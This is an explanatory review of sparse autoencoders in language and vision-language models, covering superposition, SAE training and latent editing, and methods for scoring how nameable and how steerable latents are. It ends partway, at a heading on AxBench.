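# Interpretability and steerability of sparse autoencoder latents in language and vision-language models

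## Sparse autoencoders and the two demands made of their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called its activation. Each layer revises this list, and the last layer predicts the next token. The individual numbers mean little to a person. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent (or often a feature), will stand for something recognisable, such as a bridge or a bug in code. Researchers also apply SAEs to vision-language models, which answer in text about an image.

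Users want to be able to name what a latent stands for, and they want the model's output to change as that name suggests when they turn the latent up or down.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation. Some neurons have a single meaning, such as those in vision models that clearly detect curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it means that knowing the neuron is active reveals little about what the model is processing.

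The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, activating one feature looks a little like activating its neighbours. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected proportions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

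In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in a small model trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. How far this carries over to large networks is an open question, as they acknowledge.

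Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must predict a different next token in each of four equally common contexts. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so a polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards.

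### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_i$ is latent i's decoder direction, the thing the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

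$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The other is an L1 penalty, which grows with each latent's activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They multiply each activation by the length of $d_i$ so that the SAE cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match.

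An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, usually many times the number of dimensions in x. Its sparsity level, written L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

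Many of those latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on the test data, a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the "34 million" SAE had roughly 12 million working latents. Much of this depends on training technique. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Only 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 after the team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. The share of latents reported as interpretable or steerable therefore depends on whether dead latents are included in the total.

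Most of the variants that appear in the literature differ in how they decide which latents are active:

- ReLU SAEs keep every positive value and rely on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues used, keep the k largest values on each token and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones.
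- JumpReLU SAEs, due to Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero, and penalise L0 directly.
- Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead: the first few latents must reconstruct x alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

The Matryoshka design addresses a problem that makes latents harder to name accurately. Training for sparsity favours using only a specific latent where a general one also applies. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) show a latent for female words that stops firing on "Lily" once a wider dictionary has a separate latent for that name. They call this absorption. The label "female words" would be nearly right for the general latent, but the latent's strongest examples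 would not reveal the exception. Nested training reduces absorption and slightly worsens reconstruction, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that it does not remove the problem.

### Where the autoencoder sits

In a language model, SAEs are usually trained on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer, expecting to find abstract concepts there, while Gao and colleagues chose a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so it has no natural neurons to inspect. An SAE could still merely rediscover neurons from earlier layers, so Templeton and colleagues checked a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary. For 82% of them, the best-matching earlier neuron had a correlation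 of 0.3 or less.

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder typically turns the image into a set of vectors, an adapter projects these into the language model's word embedding space, and the language model reads them alongside the user's question. Researchers usually put the SAE inside the vision encoder, before the adapter. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 22 of CLIP, the image encoder in the open model LLaVA. An edit there has to pass through the rest of the encoder, the adapter and the entire language model before it can change the answer.

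### Editing a latent

Researchers change a latent in three ways. *Clamping* sets its activation to a chosen value α, whatever the input. *Adding the decoder direction* $d_j$ means adding $s\,d_j$ to the model's own activation, where the steering factor s sets the strength. *Ablation* sets the latent to zero or to a reference value such as its average.

Adding the decoder direction leaves the rest of the model's activation as it was. Clamping and ablation go through the SAE's reconstruction, so the researcher has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Templeton and colleagues kept it. They split the activation into reconstruction and error, edited the reconstruction, and put the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the same procedure and write it out in equations, which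 simplify to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j$$

When the reconstruction error is added back, clamping a latent is equivalent to adding a multiple of its decoder direction, where the multiple is the clamp value minus the latent's original activation. If the latent was inactive, this is the same as adding the decoder direction scaled by the clamp value.

Leaving the error out gives $x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j$, which alters the activation even when α equals the latent's current value. Kulkarni and colleagues appear to work this way: they overwrite the latent, decode, and pass the result to LLaVA. The effect of omitting the error can be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, without editing any latent, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. An experiment that discards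 the error should therefore compare its edited output with the output from the unedited reconstruction, so that damage caused by the SAE is not attributed to the latent.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and its SAE has three latents, which someone has named "bridges", "Korean text" and "prices". Their decoder directions are

$$d_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6), \quad d_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6), \quad d_3 = (0,\ -1)$$

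The second coordinate is a polysemantic neuron because it rises for both bridges and Korean text. Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, with a bias of −0.2 for each, and the decoder bias is zero.

The activation x = (2, 1) has products of 2.2, −1 and −1 with the three directions. After the bias and the ReLU, the latents are f = (2, 0, 0), so only "bridges" is active. Decoding gives 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which leaves an error of (0.4, −0.2). A latent value of 2.2 would have reconstructed x more closely, with a squared error of 0.16 instead of 0.20. But if λ is 0.4, the full loss is 1.04 at 2.2 and 1.00 at 2, so training pushes the latent toward the smaller value. This effect, called "shrinkage", led researchers to look for alternatives to the L1 penalty.

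Clamping the "Korean text" latent to 5 moves the reconstruction to (1.6, 1.2) + 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−2.4, 4.2). Adding the error back gives the model (−2, 4), which equals x + 5$d_2$. Ablating "bridges" instead would leave (0.4, −0.2) if the error is added back and (0, 0) if it is not.

The clamp also changes a latent it did not target. Encoding the edited activation (−2, 4) gives f = (0.6, 3.8, 0), so "bridges" has dropped from 2 to 0.6. This happens because its direction is not at right angles to that of "Korean text". Some overlap is unavoidable with three directions in a plane, and a dictionary with millions of latents in a few thousand dimensions has the same problem in milder form.

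### A nameable meaning and a predictable effect

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues set out both demands as conditions for a useful decomposition. A person should be able to describe which inputs activate a latent and how changing the latent affects later layers, and the two descriptions should be consistent.

The two conditions depend on different parts of the network. Whether a latent fires depends on the input, the layers up to the SAE and the latent's encoder weights, while the effect of an edit depends on the decoder direction and everything after the SAE. The toy example shows how little one condition constrains the other. Suppose the rest of the model uses the activation only through the sum 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. This sum is 2 for both the original activation (2, 1) and the edited one (−2, 4), and it would stay at 2 however high the latent was clamped, because the "Korean text" direction contributes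 nothing to it. Steering with the latent would therefore have no effect, even if it fired on Korean text and nothing else.

The standard training loss has no term that makes a latent's effect match its name. It rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction and, as Bricken and colleagues point out, does not use downstream effects. They considered this an advantage because effects not used in training can serve as an independent check on the latents. It also means that researchers must test each latent to see whether its name and effect agree, and later studies, including Kulkarni and colleagues', have found that they often do not.

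Templeton and colleagues warn that a latent could respond consistently to something yet have no function, so examples of text that activates it do not establish a causal link to behaviour. On two prompts, they compared how strongly latents were active with how much ablating each one changed the output, and found a correlation of 0.12. A gradient-based estimate of each latent's influence correlated with the effect of ablation at 0.81. Two prompts are a small sample, but they show that the most active latents need not be the ones that affect the output most.

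The latent that became known to the public was both interpretable and steerable. It belonged to the 34-million dictionary and fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and would tell of a car longing to cross the bridge when asked for a love story. Anthropic called the edit a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The demonstration made it easy to expect that any latent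 with a clear name could also be used to steer the model.

The experiment behind the demonstration is weaker evidence for that expectation than it may seem. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and the three presented beside it because they had straightforward interpretations, and say that these four are not representative of the dictionary. They also compared latents with steering vectors built from a handful of example texts. Only the latent steered usefully in five of seven cases, but they already knew that the latent worked in all seven.

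The bridge latent's name fits its strongest activations, but weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early set of reader's notes, objects that most of the time the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The steering used values well above the latent's normal range. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting effects typically required values a latent never reaches on ordinary text, while values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense.

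## Scoring whether a latent in a language model can be named

The name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strongest activations of its latent well and the weaker ones less well. Measuring such a fit by hand would mean reading dozens of passages for each latent, and a large dictionary has millions of latents. Researchers therefore use language models to measure it, a procedure they call automated interpretability. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another, the judge, uses only that description to predict where the latent fires in passages the explainer was not given. The latent's interpretability score measures how good those predictions are.

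Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Later versions differ in what the judge predicts and which passages it is given, and both choices affect the score a good deal.

### Writing the description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that several later studies follow. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent fired.

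The choice of text affects which latents can receive a score, so a latent can count as dead in one study and receive a score in another. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for the open model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never fired on this sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's own training data, only 1% never fired.

For each latent, Paulo and colleagues drew 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the latent fired, and listed how strongly it fired on each. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for a concise description. One latent fired on phrases such as "will return to", "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back". Llama described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. The team expects the pipeline to describe latents that respond to patterns over longer passages badly, because the excerpts are too short to show those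 patterns. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored little better than Llama's, and both scored about as well as a person's.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues tested descriptions by *simulation*. The judge estimates how strongly the latent fires on every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually simulate only a few passages per latent and favour those with the strongest activations.

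Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation puts too much effort into predicting how strongly a latent fires. A latent is inactive on almost all text, so predicting *whether* it fires matters more. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the latent from passages that do not, and they propose tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

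A description can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in legal documents. A judge given the description "the word 'the'" can do well at fuzzing because the description identifies the token, but it will do badly at detection because nearly every passage contains that word. With the description "legal documents", the judge will do well at detection even though the description doesn't identify the token. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

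People also rated how well 81 descriptions matched a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and each automated score, with the estimated cost when Llama 70B is the judge. Embedding scoring doesn't use a judge, since it compares numerical representations of the description and the passage.

| Method | What the test requires | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
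|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate the activation on every token | $18,700, or $3,600 with a shortcut that many commercial models do not allow | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compare representations of description and passage | about $50 | 0.32 |

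With only 81 descriptions, the differences among the top three methods are too small to rank them. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 are high enough to sort good descriptions from bad ones in bulk, but too low to judge any single latent reliably.

### SAEBench's score

A variant of detection has become a common way to score whole dictionaries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it among eight measures of SAE quality. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score 90 SAEs and describes the procedure in detail.

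The benchmark takes a sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model first sees 15 windows of 21 tokens each. Ten contain the latent's highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. From these it writes the description. It then receives 14 new windows in shuffled order:

- 2 windows with top activations
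- 2 windows from the draw that favours stronger activations
- 10 windows chosen at random from the corpus

A window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum value anywhere in it. If $y_m$ is 1 for an active window and 0 for an inactive one, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction, the latent's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

The score is the share of windows that the judge labels correctly. Wang and colleagues call it "average precision" in their main text, but their formula computes plain accuracy.

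Accuracy overstates how good a description is when most of the correct answers are the same. A rarely firing latent will be inactive on all ten random windows, so a judge that ignores the description and always answers "inactive" scores 10/14, or about 0.71. Only the range from 0.71 to 1 is therefore informative. If the judge recognises the two strongest windows, misses the two weaker ones and gets the rest right, the latent scores 12/14, or about 0.86, which is halfway between the scores for an empty description and a perfect one.

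The floor is lower for latents that fire more often. If a latent is active in a share p of random windows, the judge that always answers "inactive" can expect to score

$$\frac{10\,(1-p)}{14}$$

This is 0.57 when p is 0.2 and 0.36 when p is 0.5. Even a modest firing rate makes p large, because the latent can fire on any of the 21 tokens in a window. A latent that fired independently on 1% of tokens would be active in about 19% of windows. A score of 0.71 is therefore no evidence that a rare latent's description is good, though it may reflect some skill if the latent is common.

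This complicates comparisons between dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores generally rise as dictionaries grow from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But if 80 latents are active per token in both, the average latent fires on 2% of tokens in the small dictionary and 0.12% in the large one. On the same assumption of independent firing, the score for always answering "inactive" rises from about 0.47 to 0.70. Real latents fire in clusters and differ widely in frequency, so this calculation overstates the shift for a typical latent, but some of the apparent gain from larger dictionaries could still come from the makeup of the test. Reporting each latent's score alongside the score for always answering "inactive" would show how much of the gain comes from the test.

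### Weak activations and false alarms

A good description should cover the passages on which the latent fires (recall) and no others (precision). The usual ways of choosing test passages overstate both.

Descriptions have lower recall when the explainer sees only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 latents. They wrote one set of descriptions from the top excerpts, one from random activating excerpts, and one from excerpts spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength. They tested each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each level, and 100 non-activating ones. The descriptions from top excerpts were concise and good at ruling out non-activating text, but they had the lowest average scores, and their accuracy fell fastest as activations weakened.

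A test restricted to top activations would have hidden this, because the explainer would describe the latent's strongest examples and the judge would check the description against more of the same. For the bridge latent, "the Golden Gate Bridge" would pass easily, and the other landmarks that activate it weakly would never appear. Broader sampling also has a drawback, since the explainer sometimes responds to mixed examples with a description too vague to be useful. SAEBench supplements the top activations with an additional sample, but that sample still favours strong activations, so the test seldom includes a latent's weakest ones.

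Precision is harder to check because random text offers few opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't", and the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'". Few random passages contain the word, so the judge will rarely make an error. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, acknowledges that these scoring methods are biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It expects the problem to worsen as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

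The share of activating passages in the test also affects how reliable the judge's flags appear. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 10,000, and a judge with the description recognises 95% of those passages but also flags 1% of the others. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, the judge classifies 97% correctly, and 95 of its 96 flags are right. On a million ordinary passages, it finds 95 of the 100 active ones but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 of its flags are right. The second figure is the relevant one for someone using the description to find where the latent fires. Counterexamples that closely resemble the activating passages would expose more of these errors than random ones do.

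### Averages that hide the busiest latents

To score a whole SAE, researchers usually average over its latents and give each one equal weight. In a set of research notes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that a badly described latent does more harm if it fires often. Someone who runs a prompt through the model and looks at the active latents will keep meeting the frequent ones, however few of them the dictionary contains. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

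$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of latent i and $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which it fires. The result is the expected score of an activation picked at random, whereas the ordinary average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary.

Suppose 9,900 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents each fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.8, while the other 100 each fire on one token in five and score 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.79. But an average token activates about 10 of the well-described latents and 20 of the poorly described ones, so the average weighted by how often each latent fires is only 0.40. Smith and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a few latents account for the entire reconstruction and all the others detect specific pairs of adjacent tokens. Such a dictionary would score very well on the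 ordinary average but explain almost nothing about the model.

Smith and colleagues found that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs contain latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. In the JumpReLU SAEs, interpretability scores tended to fall as firing frequency rose, at every sparsity level. Unweighted average scores had no clear pattern across types of SAE, but weighted averages fell for nearly all types as more latents were active per token.

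Training does little to discourage frequent latents, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, and a penalty on it is the same whether the activity is spread evenly or concentrated in a few latents. When Smith and colleagues added a term that penalises high frequencies more heavily, most of the frequent latents disappeared, reconstruction became slightly worse, and the weighted scores tended to be better than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs. A reader objected that frequent latents might reflect something the model represents on most tokens, in which case splitting them up would raise the scores but make the dictionary less faithful to the model. The team agreed that this was plausible.

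Weighting by frequency also makes the score depend more on the corpus. A latent that fires mostly in conversations gets more weight in a test on chat than in one on web pages, so two weighted averages are comparable only if they are computed on the same text.

### Whether a repeated test gives the same score

A score is of little use for choosing latents if it changes each time someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) aimed for about 250 active latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored them repeatedly, varying the corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. For each kind of change, they calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. A share of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and they treat anything below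 0.5 as poor.

Rewording the description made little difference to detection, which reached 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. With new passages from the same corpus, detection fell to 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and simulation fell to about zero on both. For both methods, the ten best latents on one set of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

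The averages were much steadier across four corpora, with mean scores on Pythia between 0.57 and 0.71 for simulation and between 0.66 and 0.69 for detection. This version of detection measures how well the judge separates active from inactive passages, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, so the average description was better than guessing but far from reliable. Individual latents can score much higher. For eight latents that fired on an arbitrary sentence, Paulo and colleagues report detection scores from 0.63, for verbs of necessity, ability or opportunity, to 0.95, for words that refer to a woman. Those figures come from a different model and a different test, so they show how much latents vary but can't be used to measure progress over time.

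Some of the instability may reflect real differences in how latents behave across corpora, since a latent that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code may be specific to one kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two corpora of general web text, where that explanation is weak. Their measure is also limited because, if most latents in a sample are about equally easy to describe, small errors will reshuffle the ranking and produce a low value even when each score is fairly accurate. In that case, the low values would be weaker evidence against the scores, but the ranking would still be unreliable.

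This instability makes it hard to compare SAE designs. On Pythia, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the SAE's architecture accounted for less than 7%. The three architectures compared might be about equally interpretable. Either way, a small difference between two SAEs, measured once on a single corpus, is poor evidence that one is better.

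The results for fuzzing are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, with a correlation of 0.69, but van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every change, including rewording, where it reached only 0.24 and 0.27. A score that noisy should not correlate so strongly with any other measure. The two teams used different models and calculated the score differently, so fuzzing may work well in one set-up and badly in another.

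### Describing a latent by its effects

All of these methods name a latent after the text that activates it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls such explanations input-based and distinguishes them from output-based ones, which are based on the latent's effect on the model's output. The two approaches can lead to different names for the same latent.

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When it is active, the model produces words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. In these passages, a word about reputation is likely to come next, but an explainer that looks for a common topic or phrase in the preceding text can easily miss this. To predict such a latent from its inputs, the judge would have to work out much of what the model computes, whereas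 a few samples of output are enough to see its effect.

To score a description of this kind, Paulo and colleagues have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent edited. A separate language model then calculates how probable the description is after each continuation. If z is the description, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{edited text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

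If the edit fills the text with words about reputation, the description "words about reputation" becomes more probable and S is positive. A strong enough edit would make any latent easy to describe, because the model would produce the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only between edits of equal strength. The team measures an edit's strength by how far it shifts the model's probabilities for the next token (the KL divergence).

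In their experiments, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. Some latents that look unnameable under the usual procedure are therefore easy to name by their effects, and a low interpretability score may only mean that the explainer looked at the inputs that activate the latent instead of its effects. However, the relationship was weak and was measured in a single layer of one model. The trained SAE also scored differently from a randomly initialised one, which is some evidence that the test measures more than the judge's tendency to accept any description.

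Describing a latent's effects directly also avoids assuming that a description that does well on the usual scores will predict the result of steering. Huang and colleagues (2023), cited by Paulo and colleagues, found that those scores do not accurately capture how well a neuron's description predicts the result of editing it. A name based on effects is more useful for steering, but it changes what a steering test can establish. If the name comes from the latent's effect on some prompts, a successful test on other prompts shows that the effect is consistent, but not that the latent responds to the same concept in the input.

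## Scoring whether editing a latent steers a language model

In a steering test, a researcher edits a latent while the model generates text and measures whether the text becomes more related to the latent's concept. Published studies differ in which latents they edit, what kind of edit they make, how strong it is, which prompts they use, and who judges the output. Each of these choices can change the score.

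Researchers use two main kinds of test. In one, they measure how a single edit changes next-token probabilities, which takes little enough compute to do for every latent in a dictionary. In the other, they have the model write whole answers, and a judge rates them.

### How strong to make the edit

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Google's Gemma 2 models with a latent for hair. When given the opening "She saw a" and a weak edit, the model wrote about a woman in the distance, dressed in black. With a well-chosen strength, it described a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". With a strong edit, it repeated "hair" until it reached the length limit.

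The range of steering factors that have an effect without causing repetition differs from latent to latent. In examples from Arad and colleagues, the best factor was 1.6 for a latent that promotes words about crime, 4 for one about profiles and 6 for one about activism. A single factor for every latent would be too weak for some and too strong for others, so researchers usually try several and keep the best. They then have to score the latent on prompts that they did not use to choose the factor. Otherwise, a latent could score well because one of a dozen attempts happened to succeed.

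Steering factors from different studies are not comparable because studies scale their edits differently. A factor of 4 can be a mild edit in one study and a severe one in another. Arad and colleagues multiply the factor by the highest activation that any latent reaches on the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) and Wang and colleagues multiply it by the highest recorded activation of the latent being steered. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the latent to a fixed value between 100 and 575.

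The kind of edit also affects the score, sometimes for unclear reasons. When the researcher adds the reconstruction error back, clamping a latent and adding its decoder direction should differ only on tokens where the latent was already active. Yet Wu and colleagues found that addition averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, on a scale from 0 to 2. They also found that clamping to low values had much the same effect on the text as clamping to high ones, which they call odd. Their equations for clamping leave out the activation function that sets inactive latents to zero. If their code does too, an inactive latent could start from a negative value, and clamping it would push the activation further than they intended.

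### Reading which tokens a latent promotes

A steering test that takes few resources to run needs a target that a program can check. As the target, Arad and colleagues use a list of tokens obtained with a method called the logit lens. They avoid written descriptions because these tend to be wrong about some of the cases where a latent matters.

In the last step of a language model, the final activation is multiplied by an "unembedding" matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a number for each token, called its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from earlier in the model. Researchers began using it in 2020 to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Applied to the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent i, it gives

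$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^\top\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. The direction most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest values, and Arad and colleagues keep the top 20. For the hair latent, the top five are all spellings of "hair" or "hairs".

The same arithmetic suggests why strong steering ends in repetition. Suppose a latent sits just before the final step, and each unit of its direction raises the logit of "hair" by 3 and that of "beard" by 1. If we ignore normalisation, adding one unit multiplies the probability of "hair" relative to "beard" by about 7, two units by about 55, and five by about 22,000, because probabilities depend exponentially on logits. Normalisation limits this growth, but a large enough edit still outweighs the rest of the activation.

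For a latent in an earlier layer, the logit lens is only an approximation because it skips the layers between the latent and the output. *Query Lens* extends the method to account for what later parts of the model do with the latent, and reports that this produces coherent lists of tokens for some latents that otherwise look uninterpretable. Layers may also represent the same thing in different ways. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this can make the logit lens hard to interpret even where it seems to work, and that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

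Arad and colleagues respond that many latents in Gemma 2 have coherent lists even in the first two layers, and that these lists match the tokens on which the latents fire. The match is good evidence that the lists are meaningful, but it doesn't establish that they predict how a latent affects the output. A latent in an early layer may point toward the word the model has just read, and later layers may use that information to predict a different word.

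### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues use the list of promoted tokens to define two scores. The *input score* measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens it promotes. They take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and record the token in each on which it fires most. If T is the collection of these tokens and $L_i$ is the list of 20 promoted tokens, the score is

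$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_i\}|}{|T|}$$

If a latent fires most strongly on a promoted token in 37 of 45 sentences, for example, its input score is 0.82.

The *output score* measures whether steering makes the promoted tokens more likely. The prompt is always "In my experience," and the steering factor is always 10. After the edit, the program finds whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains |V| tokens, then

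$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

$$S_{out} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

The original value is close to zero for most latents, since few would promote a natural continuation of "In my experience,". The program can therefore skip computing it and run the model just once per latent. This takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor, or a little over a day for a dictionary of 16,000 latents.

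The rank barely affects the output score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely promoted token after a strong edit.

The hair latent, in layer 22, has an output score of 0.81, which means that after the edit the model gave at least an 81% probability to a single hair word as the continuation of "In my experience,". Its input score is 0, so none of the tokens on which it fired most strongly was on its list of promoted tokens. The latent could still be interpretable, because the input score measures whether a latent fires on the same words it promotes, while an interpretability score measures whether a description predicts where it fires. For example, a latent that fired on "curly" or "blonde" in anticipation of "hair" would also have an input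 score of 0, but a person could easily describe it.

The other example is a latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary". The top tokens it promotes are spellings of the same word, and its input score is 0.82. Its output score is only 0.000005, even though its activating text and promoted tokens suggest it would be ideal for making the model write "primary". Given the opening "She saw a", a weak edit produced the same sentence about the woman in black, and a medium edit produced a sentence about a teacher. A strong edit made the model write "school" repeatedly, with an occasional "primary school".

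Arad and colleagues explain that the model continued as if it had just read the word "primary". The latent appears to carry information to later layers about which word came last, and "school" naturally follows "primary". The latent therefore had a strong effect on the output, but the output score did not capture it because "school" was not one of the tokens the latent was expected to promote. The sentence about a teacher, which they record as no effect, may be an early sign of the same effect, but one sentence is too little to tell. They found that latents like "primary" are typical of early layers and latents like "hair" of late ones.

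### Rating whole answers with AxBench

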